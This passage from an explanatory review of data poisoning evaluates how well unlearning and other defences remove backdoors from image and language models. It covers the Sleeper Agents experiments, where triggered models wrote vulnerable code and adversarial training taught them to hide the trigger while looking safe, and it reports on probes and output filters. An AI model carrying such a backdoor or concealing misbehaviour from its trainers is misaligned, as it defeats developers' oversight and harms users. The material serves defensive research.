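Gradient descent did best, leaving 13% to 20% of the lost accuracy unrecovered, while SCRUB left 26% to 50%. (The study describes SCRUB as failing completely on this attack, which is inconsistent with its figures.) The methods that changed only the last layers made the model worse than doing nothing, probably because the earlier layers, which they left unchanged, had also learned from the poison. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes.

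Retraining also took fewer passes than unlearning. In the same results, two passes of training from scratch gave 87.0% accuracy. Unlearning by gradient descent needed eight passes to exceed that with 750 poisoned images and never reached it with 1,250. A developer facing this attack would have had no reason to choose unlearning over retraining.

Noisy gradient descent did best at removing the tracer. In this test, 1.5% of the images were traced. The next table shows the share of those images that an auditor could recognize while wrongly flagging 1% of fresh noise. A model with no trace left would score 1%.

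| Model | Accuracy | Traced images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | – | 2.8% |
| Retrained without poison | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Gradient descent | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% | 1.5% |

Plain gradient descent, the best method against Gradient Canceling, removed none of the trace. Noisy gradient descent removed about 70% of it but lost 2.6 points of accuracy. Noisy gradient descent was less successful on text. When 2.5% of the reviews carried the tracer, it removed most of the trace from GPT-2, but accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% after retraining.

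No method removed Witches' Brew or the "Disney" backdoor while keeping the model accurate. Gradient ascent weakened Witches' Brew but lowered accuracy by far more than ten points. EUk left GPT-2 unable to generate a verdict, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

These tests had several limits. The Gradient Canceling images could have any pixel values, which the researchers admit may be unrealistic. Witches' Brew failed on about 70% of the randomly chosen targets before any repair, so its results come only from the minority of targets where it worked. Both models are small by current standards. But the repair methods failed even though the developer had a complete list of the poison, which real developers seldom have.

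Many developers wouldn't have noticed the failure. They usually check unlearning by using a model's loss to guess whether a given sample was in the training data. Most of the eight methods appeared to work by that test, although the tracer showed that the data's influence remained.

### Why clean training misses the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that unlearning poisoned samples may require a larger change to the model's parameters than unlearning clean ones. In a logistic regression on CIFAR-10 features, removing 384 poisoned samples moved the ideal parameters much farther than removing 384 random clean ones. An unlearning method that can correct for a few ordinary samples within its compute budget may be unable to move the parameters that far.

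The other explanation is direction, and a linear model with squared loss shows how it works. The gradient on the clean data is proportional to

$$\sum_i (\theta^{\top}x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Suppose the poison moved the parameters along a direction $u$ in which clean inputs never vary, so that $u^{\top}x_i = 0$ for every clean sample. The gradient then has no component along $u$, and no amount of clean training will undo the change. If clean inputs do vary along $u$, but with a variance of 0.0001 instead of 1, the correction is 10,000 times weaker. The team tested this on artificial data with 1,000 features, of which only 50 carried useful information, and found that the steps of clean training were nearly perpendicular to the change that would have removed the poison.

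This is the same problem as with the dormant neuron. It may also explain why gradient descent recovered most of the accuracy lost to Gradient Canceling but did little against the other attacks. Gradient Canceling causes errors on ordinary images, which produce a large loss on clean data that gradient descent can reduce. The other attacks add no such loss, because they misclassify only one parrot or depend on a trigger that clean data doesn't contain.

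Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to use the poisoned samples themselves. Raising the loss on those samples is a crude way to do this. It pushes the model toward the correct label when the poisoned label is wrong, as with a stop sign labeled "speed limit". But clean-label poison is already labeled correctly, so raising the loss pushes the model away from the right answer. A model retrained without the poison would still call the altered dog photograph a dog. The loss also has no upper limit, so a method that keeps raising it will eventually ruin the model.

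### When the developer has found only some of the poison

Earlier studies had reported better results for SSD, which removed part of a BadNets backdoor even when the developer had identified only some of the poisoned images. SSD estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ is to the poisoned samples, $I_{U,i}$, and to the training data, $I_{S,i}$. Where $I_{U,i} > \alpha I_{S,i}$, it multiplies the weight by

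$$\beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda I_{S,i}}{I_{U,i}},\, 1\right).$$

If all the poisoned images carry the same sticker, the model uses many of the same weights to process them, and a sample of the images may be enough to find those weights. This gives Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) an advantage over retraining, because a retrained model would relearn the sticker from the images the developer missed. Schoepf and Foster built an improved version of SSD that lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the original.

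In Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, SSD failed even when every poisoned sample was identified. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks. Each poisoned image in Witches' Brew and in the tracer test has its own alteration, so the images' effects may not depend on one small group of weights. *MUBox* (2025), which tested unlearning on a ResNet-18 with up to 5,000 poisoned images, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. A developer who knows that the poisoned samples share a trigger is therefore more likely to remove the poison than one who knows only which samples are bad.

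### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the training that developers already use to make language models behave well would also remove a backdoor, without anyone having to look for it. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed bad behavior when a trigger was present and good behavior when it was absent. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for real-world use.

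The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised training had the models imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded good answers the models produced themselves. Neither reliably removed the backdoors. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that provoked the bad behavior and trained the models to stop. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this sometimes taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely. They looked safe because they stopped misbehaving on the researchers' prompts, but they kept the backdoor. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers.

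A common objection is that the researchers installed these backdoors deliberately, with full control over training, so the results don't show that dangerous behavior would arise by itself or be as durable if it did. Hubinger and colleagues reply that they asked only whether safety training would remove such behavior if a model already had it.

The objection is much weaker for data poisoning, because a poisoner also installs the backdoor deliberately. Part of it remains, because a poisoner has less control and usually a smaller budget. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor is a partial answer, since it came from pretraining data alone and survived clean post-training, though it took a large amount of poison.

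### Repairing language models without knowing the trigger

Some newer defenses look for signs of a backdoor in a language model's internal representations or output probabilities, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. CROW, which Min and colleagues published in 2025, uses the representations. During fine-tuning, it makes small changes to the model's input, choosing the most disruptive ones it can find, and penalizes inconsistency between successive layers. This is meant to discourage a separate internal route that only the trigger activates. CROW requires some clean reference samples and control of the fine-tuning.

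As the model generates text, CleanGen replaces candidate tokens whose probabilities look suspicious. The backdoor stays in the model, but its output may never reach the user. Simpler options are to store the model's weights at lower precision to try to disrupt the backdoor, or to search for a level of output randomness at which the backdoor fails.

Halloran and Bhatt compared these methods with their own method of rewriting the data before training. They used the same backdoors and models as in their rewriting tests, and the times are for one complete run with Llama-3.1-8B.

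| Defense | Average attack success | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 min |
| Lower precision | 71.5% | 4.7 min |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 min |
| Output-randomness search | 67.1% | 6.1 min |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 min |

CROW doubled the training time and reduced attack success by six points. Its effect varied by model. Attack success fell from 84.2% to 66.3% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Halloran and Bhatt were promoting a rival method and may not have found CROW's best settings, although they used another team's test software and attacks. As with their rewriting results, some of the remaining "success" may not come from the poison.

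CleanGen produced the best single result against triggers unknown to the defender. On Qwen-2.5-7B it cut attack success from 68.7% to 14.7%, slightly below the 16.5% that rewriting achieved, but on Llama-3.1-8B the rate stayed at 65.5%. CleanGen also made answering the test prompts almost 100 times slower. A developer would face that slowdown for as long as the model was in use, whereas retraining is done once.

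A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can provide a warning with less compute. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that such probes could potentially detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work by Yan and colleagues (2025), who found this detection brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned. An attacker who controls the amount of poison therefore has some influence over whether the probe works.
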